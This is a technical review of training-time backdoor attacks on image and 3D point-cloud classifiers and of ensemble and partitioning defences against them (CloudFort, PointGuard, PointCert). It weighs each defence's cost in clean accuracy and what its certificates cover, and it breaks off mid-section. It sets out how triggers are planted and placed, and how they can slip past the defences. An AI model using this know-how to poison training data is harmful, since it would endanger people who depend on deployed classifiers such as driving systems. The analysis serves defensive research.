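# Ensemble and spatial-partitioning defences against training-time backdoors, and what they cost in clean accuracy

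## Backdoors, triggers and the three things a defence can split

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model learns from poisoned training data and shows only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On ordinary inputs, the model performs about as well as one trained on clean data. When the trigger is present, it gives the output the attacker chose. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) classes backdoors as attacks on both training and testing, because the attacker has to poison the training data and later add the trigger to an input once the model is in use. In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves training alone and perturbs a specific input until the model gets it wrong.

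Attackers often change only a small part of the input or training data, such as a few pixels covered by a sticker or a few dozen samples among thousands. One family of defences exploits this by splitting the input, the training data or the features into parts, so that the attack affects only some of the resulting predictions. These defences then base their decision on the pattern of predictions. Because each prediction uses less information, accuracy on untampered inputs usually falls.

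### Planting a backdoor in an image classifier

Much later work builds on an attack that Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, first tried on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Before the attack, their network classified the digits with 99.5% accuracy. They copied random training images, added one bright pixel to the bottom right corner of each copy, gave the copies a wrong label of their choosing (such as 5 for a 1) and retrained the network on the mixture. That corner is dark in every original image, so no clean digit could trigger the backdoor by accident. Across all 90 pairings of true and false digit, the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the attack failed on at most 0.09% of the images with the pixel.

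When a 1 is labelled as a 5, the label contradicts the image's content, and only the trigger connects the image to its label, as Goldblum and colleagues explain. The trigger is also easy to learn, so training drives the network to rely on it.

Gu and colleagues then attacked a traffic-sign detector, using a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower as triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note. Stop signs were the source class (the true class of the triggered input) and speed-limit signs the target class (the class the attacker wants). Depending on the trigger, the detector classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of the triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on clean signs was 90.0% before the attack, and 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% after it with the square, bomb and flower respectively. With the bomb trigger, however, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs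 dropped from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a user who checked each class separately might well have noticed. When the researchers stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The attacker in these experiments runs the training. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* that an attacker doesn't need this control. Their attacker doesn't know the model or the rest of the training data, and can only add samples to that data. A poisoning budget (the number of training samples the attacker inserts, removes or alters) of around 50, against some 600,000 clean samples, was enough for more than 90% of triggered inputs to fool a face-recognition system. The trigger could be a pair of reading glasses.

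### Point clouds and a trigger of 32 points

A point cloud is a set of 3D points that represents the surface of an object or scene, and it usually comes from a laser scanner or depth camera. It has no pixels and its points have no particular order, so an attacker cannot simply stamp a patch on it.

Most experiments on point clouds use ModelNet40, which holds 12,311 computer-aided design models in 40 categories such as chairs, lamps and airplanes. Of these, 9,843 are for training and 2,468 for testing. The dataset comes from ModelNet, a larger collection that Wu, Song and colleagues (2014) assembled in *3D ShapeNets*. The models are not scans, and they lack much of the clutter and occlusion of a real street.

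The three recurring classifiers are PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN. PointNet processes every point separately and then applies max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value of each feature across all points. The order of the points therefore makes no difference, and only the "critical points", those that supply a maximum, affect the classification. *CloudFort* (Lan, Yang et al., 2024) describes PointNet++ as a hierarchical extension that captures local features at several scales, and DGCNN as a network that treats the cloud as a graph and learns local and global features by graph convolution.

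In *A Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Cloud Classifiers*, Xiang, Miller and colleagues (2021) attacked all three. Their Point Cloud Backdoor Attack adds a small cluster of points, usually 32, to an object. The attacker replaces a cloud X with X ∪ V, where V consists of the points u₁ + c, u₂ + c and so on. The vector c sets the cluster's position and the vectors u set its shape. In the physical world, the cluster could be a ball that a pedestrian carries past a car's scanner.

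The attacker chooses the location using a surrogate, a PointNet trained on the attacker's own 1,000 point clouds. The attacker looks for the spot closest to the source-class objects where adding a single point raises the surrogate's average probability for the target class by at least 0.02. This nudges the poisoned samples towards the target class, so the victim model has less to learn. In one version of the trigger, the points lie at random on a sphere whose radius makes their spacing similar to that of the object's own points, so an outlier filter is unlikely to discard them.

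Xiang and colleagues backdoored PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN by adding 15 poisoned clouds to 8,843 clean ones from ModelNet40. They tested seven pairs of source and target class, such as chair to toilet, and four cluster shapes. In every test, the classifier assigned at least 87% of triggered objects to the target class, even though it randomly discarded half of each cloud's 2,048 points before classifying it. Without poisoning, the three classifiers labelled 88.5%, 91.5% and 91.4% of clean objects correctly, and in the full results no poisoned classifier fell more than 1.3 points below its own baseline.

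Location mattered more than shape. For one class pair, the researchers placed the cluster at 50 random spots, at the same average distance from the objects. All 50 attacks did worse than the optimised one, and some were unreliable. PointNet's max-pooling helps explain why so few points are enough. In all 36 example clouds the researchers inspected, some of the trigger points were among the critical points.

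### Triggers that cover the whole input

The bright pixel, the Post-it and the cluster are all localised triggers. Each occupies a small region, so a defender who happens to remove that region also removes the trigger.

Other triggers leave no such region. An attacker can blend a faint pattern into an entire picture. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) instead warps the whole image with a smooth field of pixel displacements so small that people rarely notice them. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, the network assigned 99.55% of warped images to the target class and still classified 94.15% of clean images correctly. The attacker in *WaNet* controls training completely, so these figures do not show what a handful of poisoned samples could do. Nguyen and Tran observe that earlier defences commonly assumed the trigger was a patch.

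Point clouds have their own backdoor triggers. *PointBA* (Li, Chen and Zhao, 2021) exploits the sensitivity of 3D models to spatial transformations such as rotation. It reports over 95% success when the attacker can relabel the poisoned samples and around 50% when the labels must stay correct. *Imperceptible and Robust Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2022) argues that routine preprocessing can weaken both added-point and rotation triggers, since outlier removal strips the added points and random rotation during training makes rotation less effective. It uses nonlinear deformations instead. *Stealthy and Robust Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Clouds* (Ning, Xie and colleagues, 2024) uniformly shifts an extra measurement attached to each point, such as the intensity of the reflected laser light, and leaves the geometry unchanged.

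Removing a corner of a warped image leaves the rest warped. A fragment of the warp may be too weak to activate the backdoor, but nothing ensures that any fragment is clean. The case for splitting the input therefore depends on the trigger being localised. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about defences that search for local anomalies.

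### Measuring an attack and a defence

Take a made-up test with 1,000 clean objects and 100 triggered chairs, where the attacker wants the answer "toilet".

| | Clean objects classified correctly | Triggered chairs called "toilet" | Triggered chairs called "chair" | Triggered chairs called something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 900 of 1,000 | 95 | 3 | 2 |
| With a defence | 820 of 1,000 | 10 | 70 | 20 |

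Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test inputs that the model classifies correctly, and here the defence lowers it from 90% to 82%. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class, and the defence lowers it from 95% to 10%. Source recovery rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to their true class, and the defence raises it from 3% to 70%. Lan and colleagues call this source inference accuracy.

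The 20 chairs in the final column are the reason to report all three. The classifier no longer assigns them to the attacker's target class, but it still misclassifies them, and a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a lamp post is hardly safer than one that mistakes him for another car. Denominators also differ between papers. Xiang and colleagues count only triggered objects from the source class, whereas the general formula in Abbasi and colleagues covers the whole test distribution.

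### Input, rows and columns

We can picture the training set as a table, with a row for each sample and a column for each feature, such as the brightness at one pixel position. The test input is one more row, which arrives later.

A defence can split the input and have the classifier label several partial versions of it. The attacker must then get the trigger into enough versions to control the decision. How many versions a trigger reaches depends on how the input is split. If the defence classifies nine separate tiles of an image, a sticker inside one tile affects one prediction in nine. If each version instead omits one of eight regions, a sticker inside one region remains in seven of the eight versions, and the defence has to recover the correct label from the one version without it. CloudFort applies this second scheme to point clouds.

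Splitting the rows, as Deep Partition Aggregation does, means dividing the training samples into separate groups, training a sub-model on each and having the sub-models vote. An inserted sample lands in one group and can corrupt only one sub-model, so the attacker needs enough poisoned samples, in enough groups, to overturn the vote. The number needed depends on the vote gap, which is the winning label's lead over the runner-up. Suppose that 100 sub-models trained on clean data would classify a chair bearing the trigger with 62 votes for "chair", 30 for "toilet" and 8 for other labels, a gap of 32. Each corrupted sub-model can switch one vote from "chair" to "toilet", which narrows the gap by two. Fifteen poisoned samples, the number in the ModelNet40 attacks above, would at worst leave "chair" ahead by 47 to 45, and a sixteenth could produce a tie. The shape of the trigger doesn't affect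 this count, so a warp gives the attacker no advantage over a patch.

With a split by columns, every sub-model trains on all the samples but receives only some of the features, and it receives the same ones at test time. The attacker must alter features that belong to enough different sub-models. If 28 sub-models each receive 28 of an MNIST image's 784 pixels, the single-pixel trigger reaches one of them, however many training images contain it. A warp would reach nearly all of them. Wrong labels complicate this defence, because a 1 labelled as a 5 has the false label in every sub-model's training data, including that of the 27 that never receive the bright pixel. Feature partition aggregation is the main defence of this type. It does not apply directly to point clouds, because unordered points give no fixed columns to divide.

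### What the defender controls

Some defenders receive a model that is already trained. In the outsourcing scenario of Gu and colleagues, a user sends off a network design, gets back trained parameters and can do little more than check accuracy on held-out data, a check that a model with a good backdoor passes. Lan and colleagues assume a defender with even fewer options, who has no access to the training data, cannot train any classifier and has no set of inputs known to be clean. Such a defender cannot split the rows or columns of the training data, but can still feed the model partial inputs and compare the answers.

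Other defenders control training but cannot vouch for their data, perhaps because they collected it from many contributors. Chen et al. and Xiang et al. attack defenders of this kind. These defenders can split all three, but they must then train many sub-models instead of one. If the attacker runs the training, as in *WaNet*, a plan to divide the training set is worthless because the attacker can ignore it.

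### Certificates and measured success rates

An attack success rate measures how often a particular attack worked against a particular defence, and it can change sharply when the attacker adjusts. Xiang and colleagues, for example, put an existing outlier filter in front of PointNet and repeated their ModelNet40 attacks. With clusters on a sphere of fixed radius, success rates, which had all been above 90%, fell to between 2% and 63%. With clusters whose spacing matched the object, success never fell below 81%. Testing only the first kind of cluster would have made the filter seem much more effective than it was.

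A certificate is a proof that no attack up to a stated size can change a prediction. The vote of 62 to 30 certifies that inserting any 15 samples cannot change that input's prediction from "chair", provided that a new sample does not alter how the defence assigns the old ones to groups. Abbasi and colleagues stress that such proofs cover a restricted family of triggers, for example local patches.

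The size must also be in units that match the attack. A limit on inserted training samples doesn't cover changes to the test input, and a limit on patch area doesn't cover a warp. A certificate guarantees only that the prediction stays the same, so a wrong prediction, such as calling a sofa a bed, can also be certified. The lack of a certificate doesn't mean that a working attack exists. In the vote above, 16 poisoned samples could force a tie only if each one corrupted a different sub-model and changed its vote from "chair" to "toilet".

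## Leaving out one region of a point cloud at a time

Lan and colleagues designed CloudFort in April 2024 for a defender who can only query a trained classifier, and it offers no certificate of robustness. If a single region of the point cloud contains the trigger, leaving that region out should change the label.

This works only if the classifier still recognises the object with a region missing, and if the trigger fits inside a region that CloudFort removes. Lan and colleagues compare the first condition to partial occlusion. They initially state that it holds for every point cloud, but then concede two exceptions. The missing region can contain the parts that identify the object, and the remaining points can resemble another class, as a chair without its back resembles a stool. Both exceptions can cause errors on clean objects.

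Lan and colleagues point out that other backdoor defences for point clouds require more of the defender. One method detects a backdoor in a model by reconstructing the trigger, but the defender must then find the poisoned samples and retrain. Another, PointCRT, detects triggered inputs by measuring how stable the model's predictions are when the input is corrupted, and it needs clean samples for reference. CloudFort needs no retraining or clean data, and it returns a label instead of only a warning. However, it runs the classifier 32 times for each object, and once more when it finds no trigger. Lan and colleagues call it lightweight, but their results include no running times.

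### Eight octants and four orientations

CloudFort divides the space around the object into eight equal octants, R₁ to R₈, using three planes, one parallel to each coordinate plane. It then forms eight partial clouds from the full cloud P, where the i-th partial cloud contains every point of P except those in Rᵢ.

Suppose an attacker has attached a cluster of points to a chair, entirely within R₃. Only the third partial cloud lacks this trigger. In the ideal case, the classifier labels that one "chair" and the other seven "toilet".

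CloudFort then rotates the three planes by 45 degrees about the x-axis and repeats the procedure. It does the same for the y-axis and the z-axis, starting each time from the original planes. This produces four groups of eight partial clouds, and the same poisoned classifier labels all 32. Leaving out an octant may remove the chair's back in one group but only part of it in another, so the rotations make the defence less dependent on a single placement of the planes.

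The groups overlap, however, because rotating the planes about an axis leaves the plane perpendicular to that axis in place. Each of the three original planes therefore appears in two of the four groups.

### From 32 labels to one

CloudFort first decides whether the object has a trigger, using two counts. The first, γ, is the number of groups in which the eight labels are not all the same, so it runs from 0 to 4. The second, δ, is the number of different labels among all 32 predictions. CloudFort declares a trigger in two situations:

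- γ = 3 and δ is at most 3
- γ = 4 and δ is at most 4

Otherwise, it declares the object clean. Lan and colleagues argue that a trigger should produce disagreement in nearly every group, but mostly between the same two labels, while a wide spread of labels suggests that the cuts have damaged the shape and caused the classifier to make errors. They justify the cut-offs by this argument and report no experiments with other values.

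If CloudFort declares the object clean, it returns the label that the classifier gives to the whole, uncut cloud. If it declares a trigger, it counts the votes n(y) for each label y across the 32 predictions and returns the label whose count is nearest to 4:

answer = the y that minimises |n(y) − 4|

The number 4 comes from the ideal case, where each of the four groups contains exactly one partial cloud without the trigger. For the triggered chair, every group splits seven to one, giving 28 votes for "toilet" and 4 for "chair". Then γ = 4 and δ = 2, so CloudFort flags a trigger. The count for "toilet" is 24 away from 4 and the count for "chair" is 0 away, so the answer is "chair". A majority vote would have returned "toilet", so the defence has to choose the minority label.

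The rule tolerates a little noise. If the classifier calls one of the four trigger-free clouds a sofa, the votes are 28, 3 and 1, and CloudFort still returns "chair". More noise can undo the defence. If instead three of the clouds that still contain the trigger are classified as "sofa", "bed" and "table", the votes are 25 for "toilet", 4 for "chair" and 1 for each of the others. With γ = 4 and δ = 5, the exception meant to protect damaged clean objects then applies, so CloudFort treats the object as clean and the attack succeeds, because the classifier's label for the whole cloud is "toilet".

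### False alarms on clean objects

CloudFort can mislabel a clean chair that the classifier labels correctly when it sees the whole cloud. Suppose that in three of the four groups, one cut removes enough of the back for the classifier to call the remainder a stool. Of the 32 votes, "chair" then has 29 and "stool" has 3. Since γ = 3 and δ = 2, CloudFort declares a trigger. The count for "chair" is 25 away from 4 and the count for "stool" is 1 away, so CloudFort returns the wrong label, "stool".

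Whether a clean chair suffers this depends on how the stray votes fall:

| Object | Votes | γ | δ | Trigger declared? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered chair | 28 toilet, 4 chair (one per group) | 4 | 2 | Yes | Chair, correct |
| Clean chair | 32 chair | 0 | 1 | No | Chair, correct |
| Clean chair | 28 chair, 4 stool (all in two groups) | 2 | 2 | No | Chair, correct |
| Clean chair | 29 chair, 3 stool (one in each of three groups) | 3 | 2 | Yes | Stool, wrong |
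| Clean chair | 29 chair, 1 stool, 1 sofa, 1 bench (one in each of three groups) | 3 | 4 | No | Chair, correct |
| Clean chair | 28 chair, 4 stool (one per group) | 4 | 2 | Yes | Stool, wrong |

The first and last rows have the same pattern of votes, with different class names. The defender doesn't know which class the attacker is targeting, so no rule based only on the pattern could classify both chairs correctly.

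Once CloudFort declares a trigger, it returns the label whose vote count is closest to 4. This is never the leading label, unless two labels tie for the lead. CloudFort declares a trigger only when the 32 votes contain at most four different labels, so the leader has at least eight votes, which is at least 4 away from 4. A label with fewer than four votes is at most 3 away, and a label with four or more is closer than the leader because it has fewer votes. Barring a tie, CloudFort therefore misclassifies a clean object whenever it raises a false alarm and the correct label leads the vote.

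When CloudFort declares no trigger, it returns the undefended classifier's prediction, so only false alarms can lower its accuracy on clean objects. Some false alarms will correct an error by luck, when the classifier mislabelled the whole cloud and the minority label is right. If clean accuracy drops by seven points, at least 7% of clean objects must have set off a false alarm.

Lan and colleagues expect the four orientations to make such failures rare. If one orientation removes an essential feature or creates a misleading shape with probability p, they put the probability that all four do so at p⁴, which is 0.8% when p = 0.3. But a false alarm requires disagreement in only three groups. If the groups failed independently, the probability of disagreement in at least three would be 4 × 0.3³ × 0.7 + 0.3⁴, or 8.4%, about ten times as high. The limits on δ would cancel some of these alarms.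 But independence is an optimistic assumption, because all four groups use the same classifier on the same object and share some cutting planes. An object that the classifier recognises by one small part is likely to cause failures in several orientations at once.

### Results against the Point Cloud Backdoor Attack

Lan and colleagues tested CloudFort on ModelNet40 against the attack described above, with 32 points placed at random on a sphere. They chose eight pairs of source and target classes at random and backdoored PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN for each pair. Each cell in the table shows the attack success rate with CloudFort in place, followed by the source recovery rate, both in percent.

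| Source and target class | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop to chair | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 5 / 95 |
| Cone to lamp | 5 / 80 | 5 / 85 | 1 / 80 |
| Chair to toilet | 14 / 79 | 1 / 93 | 5 / 75 |
| Keyboard to stairs | 0 / 95 | 0 / 100 | 5 / 95 |
| Bed to glass box | 9 / 82 | 4 / 93 | 9 / 84 |
| Bottle to car | 0 / 95 | 0 / 97 | 3 / 95 |
| Car to plant | 94 / 2 | 76 / 24 | 63 / 12 |
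| Person to car | 10 / 75 | 5 / 85 | 0 / 80 |

On seven of the eight pairs, the attack succeeds at most 14% of the time. For three of those pairs (laptop to chair, cone to lamp and chair to toilet), Xiang and colleagues measured success rates between 87% and 100% with the same kind of cluster and no defence. The reduction is large, even allowing for separate training runs.

Recovery of the true class is less complete. With PointNet, CloudFort labels 75% of triggered people as people and 10% as cars, which leaves 15% with another wrong label. With DGCNN, it labels 20% of triggered chairs as neither chair nor toilet. The minority label that CloudFort chooses sometimes results from the cuts and isn't the true class.

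The experiment includes no other defence. Lan and colleagues criticise PointGuard, a certified voting defence, for losing too much accuracy on clean objects, but they did not run it on the same models.

### How much clean accuracy CloudFort loses

With CloudFort, clean accuracy ranges from 79.4% to 82.3% for PointNet, 83.9% to 84.8% for PointNet++, and 78.9% to 81.2% for DGCNN. In their abstract, Lan and colleagues claim that CloudFort improves security "without compromising their accuracy on benign samples". Checking this claim requires the accuracy of the same poisoned models without the defence, but the paper shows those values only in plots, so readers can't calculate the exact loss.

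Xiang and colleagues report the clean accuracy of poisoned, undefended models for the three pairs that both papers cover, using the same kind of cluster, which gives an approximate baseline. In this table, the first figure is theirs and the second is CloudFort's.

| Classifier | Laptop to chair | Cone to lamp | Chair to toilet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 88.8 / 81.3 | 88.9 / 82.3 | 88.7 / 81.0 |
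| PointNet++ | 91.5 / 84.7 | 91.2 / 84.0 | 91.0 / 84.6 |
| DGCNN | 91.5 / 78.9 | 90.8 / 79.9 | 91.0 / 80.4 |

The gap in clean accuracy averages about 7 points for PointNet and PointNet++, and 11 for DGCNN. With the defence, DGCNN makes more than twice as many errors on clean objects. It is more accurate than PointNet and about as accurate as PointNet++ without the defence, but less accurate than PointNet with it.

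The gaps are estimates because they compare different models from different training runs. Lan and colleagues rotated and jittered their training objects at random, and differences in training could explain part of the gap. Sampling error explains little of it, since an accuracy near 81% on 2,468 test objects has a margin of about 1.5 points either way. If CloudFort had not reduced clean accuracy at all, the undefended models of Lan and colleagues would have to be 6 to 13 points less accurate than those of Xiang and colleagues on the same benchmark. That is possible, but a substantial loss from false alarms is more likely. Lan and colleagues could show which explanation is right by publishing the undefended accuracies, or the share of clean objects for which CloudFort declares a trigger.

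A seven-point loss in clean accuracy matters because most objects that a deployed classifier receives are clean. If one object in a thousand carries a trigger, then among 100,000 objects a perfect defence could prevent at most 100 successful attacks, while a seven-point loss would add about 7,000 ordinary errors. An attacker chooses when and where triggered errors happen, so one may do far more harm than an ordinary error. Still, a defender who considers attacks rare has good reason to want a lower false-alarm rate.

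### CloudFort without the rotated planes

Lan and colleagues also tried a simplified version that uses only the original planes, so it makes eight predictions instead of 32. It replaces the test on γ and δ with simpler rules based on two ideal patterns: eight matching labels for a clean object, and seven matching labels and one different label for a triggered object.

Lan and colleagues compared the full and simplified versions on seven pairs and three classifiers. The simplified version had lower clean accuracy in all 21 comparisons, by 1.8 to 8.0 points, and its accuracy ranged from 72.1% to 82.4%. The largest drop was for PointNet on keyboard to stairs, from 80.1% to 72.1%. They describe the overall decrease as slight, but it is considerable when added to the loss that the full version probably causes.

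Protection changed much less. Averaged over the seven pairs, attack success fell from 5.4% with the full version to 2.7% with the simplified one for PointNet, stayed at 2.1% for PointNet++ and rose from 4.0% to 7.7% for DGCNN. Average source recovery changed by less than four points for every classifier. The extra orientations and the more elaborate test thus seem mainly to limit the loss of clean accuracy, while giving DGCNN some additional protection.

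This fits the account of false alarms. In a single group, one stray label can produce the same seven-to-one pattern as a triggered object, whereas the full version requires disagreement in at least three groups. However, the simplified version changes both the number of orientations and the decision rule, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. The comparison also omits car to plant, the pair on which the full version failed.

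### Why triggered cars still become plants

For the car-to-plant pair, CloudFort leaves the attack success rate at 94% for PointNet, 76% for PointNet++ and 63% for DGCNN. Clean accuracy for those models is 80.8%, 84.2% and 79.9%, in line with the other pairs, so a defender who monitored only clean accuracy would not notice the failure.

Under its decision rule, CloudFort can return "plant" for a triggered car either by missing the trigger and returning the classifier's label for the whole cloud, or by declaring a trigger and choosing "plant" as the minority label. The second is unlikely, because at least seven of every eight partial clouds still contain some or all of the trigger, so "plant" should lead the vote. Most of the failures are therefore probably missed triggers, which occur when at least two groups agree unanimously or when the votes include too many different labels. Lan and colleagues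 do not publish the votes, which would show which of these happened.

Lan and colleagues suggest that cars and plants look alike to the classifier. If a car with the trigger's octant removed still resembles a plant, the predictions in its group will all agree and CloudFort will have nothing to detect. To test this, they repeated the attack on PointNet with car as the source class but different targets. With "flower pot" as the target, attack success was 6% and source recovery was 92%. With "bathtub", they were 18% and 74%.

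They then plotted the features that the poisoned PointNet computes for objects of these classes, using UMAP, a method that compresses many dimensions into two for display. In the plot, one car lay in the middle of the plants, but no cars overlapped with the flower pots or the bathtubs.

This evidence is weak because it rests on three target classes, one classifier and a single misplaced car, and because a two-dimensional picture can distort distances between high-dimensional features. Overlap also doesn't explain the bathtub result, since its 18% success rate is higher than the rate on any of the seven pairs that CloudFort handled well.

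In this comparison, replacing "plant" with "flower pot" as the target class can also move the trigger, because the attack of Xiang and colleagues optimises the cluster's position for each pair of source and target classes. That position may matter more than any resemblance between the classes, since no single octant contains a cluster that lies across a cutting plane. A cleaner experiment would keep the cluster in one place and change only the label on the poisoned samples.

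### Zero percent of how many objects?

Some of the attack success rates probably come from only 20 test objects. Laptops, cones, keyboards and people are the source classes in four of the eight pairs. For these pairs, Lan and colleagues report 48 rates of attack success and source recovery across the full and simplified versions, and 47 are multiples of 5%, as expected if each class had 20 test objects. The exception, 1% for DGCNN on cone to lamp, is impossible with 20 objects and may be a misprint. All the attack success rates that Xiang and colleagues report for cones are also multiples of 5%. This evidence is strong but indirect, since neither paper states the number of test objects in each class.

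If it is right, a reported 0% is weaker evidence than it looks, because an attack that succeeds 14% of the time would still fail on all 20 objects in about one experiment in 20. Five of the seven zeros in the results for the full version come from these four source classes. The other two are for bottles, where figures such as 97% and 3% are consistent with 100 test objects. With 100 objects, zero successes would rule out a true rate above about 3% with 95% confidence.

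The same caution applies to small differences between classifiers. For laptop to chair, the difference between 0% for PointNet and 5% for DGCNN may come from a single laptop. The tables also give only one figure for each classifier and pair, with no spread over repeated training runs. The car-to-plant failure is better supported, because its figures, such as 63% and 94%, again suggest 100 objects, and all three classifiers show it.

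### Evidence since 2024

CloudFort appears to have remained a preprint. Non-exhaustive searches up to October 2026 found no journal or conference version of the paper by Lan and colleagues, and no independent test of the method. All the measured results therefore come from its designers, who tested it on one dataset against one attack.

Xiang and colleagues also tried their attack on vehicles and humans from KITTI, a collection of laser scans of real streets, using those two groups as the classes. The attack succeeded at least 87% of the time, and undefended accuracy on clean objects was above 99%. CloudFort has no published results on such scans, which could be harder for it. A laser scanner records only the surfaces that face it, so a scanned object, unlike a ModelNet40 design, is already missing part of its shape before CloudFort removes an octant. With two classes, δ also can't exceed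 2, so the exception for a wide spread of labels would never apply, and any object that produced disagreement in three groups would count as triggered.

*MIRAGE* (Parsons and Li, 2026), a later paper, discusses CloudFort but does not test it. Parsons and Li attacked detectors that locate and label all the objects in a driving scene. By poisoning 0.5% of the training data, they made PointPillars, a widely used detector, report 73% of triggered pedestrians and cyclists as cars. They argue that CloudFort does not carry over to detectors because it assumes one label for each input, whereas a detector returns a varying number of boxes. Removing an octant from a street scene could delete one pedestrian, cut a car in half and leave a cyclist untouched. The defender would then have to work out which boxes in the 32 partial scenes refer to the same object before counting votes.

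## Voting over small groups of points, and what its guarantee covers

CloudFort classifies large partial clouds, most of which still contain the trigger, so it has to pick out a minority label. Two older defences use much smaller samples, most of which contain no trigger points, so an ordinary majority vote can return the right label. Both also offer certificates, because one can calculate how many samples a given number of added points can affect. These defences were designed against evasion attacks, so applying their certificates to backdoors requires a further argument.

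### Random samples of 16 points

*PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) draws k points at random from a point cloud and classifies them. It repeats this 10,000 times and returns the most frequent label. In the main experiments, k is 16 and each ModelNet40 cloud has 2,048 points.

Suppose an attacker adds r points to a cloud of n points. The probability that a sample contains none of them is

q = C(n, k) / C(n + r, k)

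where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k points from n. These untouched samples could equally have come from the original cloud, so the labels occur among them in the original proportions. Let p₁ be the winning label's share of the vote on the original cloud and p₂ the runner-up's. In the worst case, every sample with an added point goes to the runner-up. The winner still stays ahead if

q·p₁ > q·p₂ + (1 − q), which is the same as p₁ − p₂ > 1/q − 1

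With 32 added points, q is 78%, and the winner needs a lead of more than 28 percentage points. If 70% of the samples from a clean chair produce "chair" and 20% produce "toilet", the added points can at worst narrow the result to 55% for "chair" and 38% for "toilet".

Liu and colleagues derive similar conditions for deleted and modified points. Classifying every possible sample is infeasible, so they use the 10,000 samples to estimate cautious bounds on p₁ and p₂. The certificate is therefore probabilistic, and for each cloud the bounds have up to a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong.

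### Groups assigned by a hash

*PointCert* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) removes the randomness by dividing the cloud into m groups that do not overlap. It writes each point's coordinates as text and applies MD5, a standard hash function that turns text into a large, random-looking number. The remainder after dividing that number by m determines the point's group, so a point with given coordinates always lands in the same group, whatever the other points are. A classifier labels every group that isn't empty, the most common label wins, and a fixed order of the labels settles ties. By default m is 400 and the clouds have about 10,000 points, so each group has about 25 points on average.

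An added or deleted point affects one group. A modified point can affect two, the group it leaves and the group it joins. Like a corrupted sub-model, each affected group can narrow the vote gap by two. The certificate therefore covers t points, where t is the largest whole number with

t ≤ (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2τ

Here τ is 1 for only additions or only deletions, and 2 for modifications or any mixture of changes. If the runner-up would win a tie, the gap counts as one vote smaller.

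For example, a chair's 400 groups might produce 250 votes for "chair", 100 for "toilet" and 50 for other labels, a gap of 150 between the top two. A trigger of 32 points reaches at most 32 groups and narrows the gap by at most 64, so "chair" would still win, at worst by 218 to 132. The certificate for this chair covers up to 74 added points, or 75 if "chair" wins ties.

This certificate has no probability of error. Zhang and colleagues also tried to make PointGuard deterministic by fixing the seed of its random number generator, but its certified accuracy was low. PointGuard's samples overlap, so without the randomness a single added point could, in the worst case, appear in all of them.

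### Scattering a trigger or cutting it out

CloudFort, by Lan and colleagues, divides the cloud by location, so the compact 32-point trigger cluster usually stays whole in seven of the eight partial clouds. PointCert instead assigns points to groups using an MD5 hash of their coordinates, so two neighbours whose coordinates differ only in the last decimal place usually land in different groups. This spreads the cluster over about 31 of the 400 groups on average, most of which receive only one trigger point. The remaining 92% of groups contain only points from the chair.

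Hashing also makes the trigger's position and shape irrelevant. CloudFort could be defeated by a cluster that lies across a cutting plane, or by 32 points scattered over the whole object, but neither arrangement raises the limit on how many groups a trigger can reach in PointCert. An attacker who knows the hash can choose which groups the points fall into by slightly changing their coordinates, but 32 points can still reach at most 32 groups.

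Hashing points into groups loses local detail. A chair without one octant keeps the dense surfaces of the other seven, whereas a hashed group is 25 points spread over the entire chair. The groups should also be similar in size, since a group with very few points is harder to classify. Zhang and colleagues compared MD5 with a simpler hash based on the average of a point's coordinates. The simpler hash produced less even groups and lower certified accuracy, although the certificate formula was the same.

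### Certified accuracy on ModelNet40

Certified accuracy is the share of test clouds that the defence labels correctly with a certificate covering at least the stated number of points. Liu and colleagues report these values for PointGuard with 16-point samples. The third column, calculated from their formulas, shows the lead the winning label needs.

| Attack | Points changed | Lead needed (percentage points) | Certified accuracy |
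|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 50 | 33 | 73.4% |
| Modification | 30 | 42 | 69.7% |
| Deletion | 100 | 55 | 64.3% |
| Deletion | 150 | 71 | 53.5% |

A vote lead large enough to withstand 50 deleted points also withstands 32 added points, which requires a lead of only 28 percentage points. Certified accuracy against 32 added points, the size of the usual trigger, is therefore at least 73.4%. An undefended PointNet scored 0% when an attack modified 30 points.

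Zhang and colleagues report that PointCert has a certified accuracy of 79% when the attacker can change 50 points in any way. With τ = 2, this means that 79% of the test clouds received the correct label with a lead of at least 200 votes out of 400. The same lead would protect the label against about 100 added points.

PointGuard scored 0% in this comparison mainly because of its sample size, k. Zhang and colleagues set k to 256 points so that both defences would have similar clean accuracy. On a cloud of 10,000 points, 27 added points are enough for more than half of such samples to contain at least one, so even a unanimous vote cannot certify a prediction against 50 added points. A smaller k lets PointGuard tolerate more changed points, but with very small samples its clean accuracy was much lower than PointCert's. PointCert has the same trade-off, since using fewer groups gives each group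 more points and raises clean accuracy, but certified accuracy then falls to zero at a smaller number of changed points.

PointCert's 79% and PointGuard's 73.4% were measured under different conditions. Thirty-two points are 0.3% of a 10,000-point cloud but 1.6% of a 2,048-point one. Zhang and colleagues also trained their classifier on only half of the training set. Density matters especially for PointCert, because 400 groups would split a 2,048-point cloud into groups of about five points. To keep about 25 points per group, the defender could use only 80 groups. A certificate for 32 added points would then require a lead of 64 votes out of 80, so nine in ten groups would have to agree.

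### Clean accuracy when each vote uses fewer points

Levi and Gilboa (2023), in *EPiC*, measured clean accuracy for several kinds of partial cloud. They built their ensemble to handle accidental damage to a scan, such as noise, missing parts and stray points. It combines three kinds of sample from a 1,024-point cloud:

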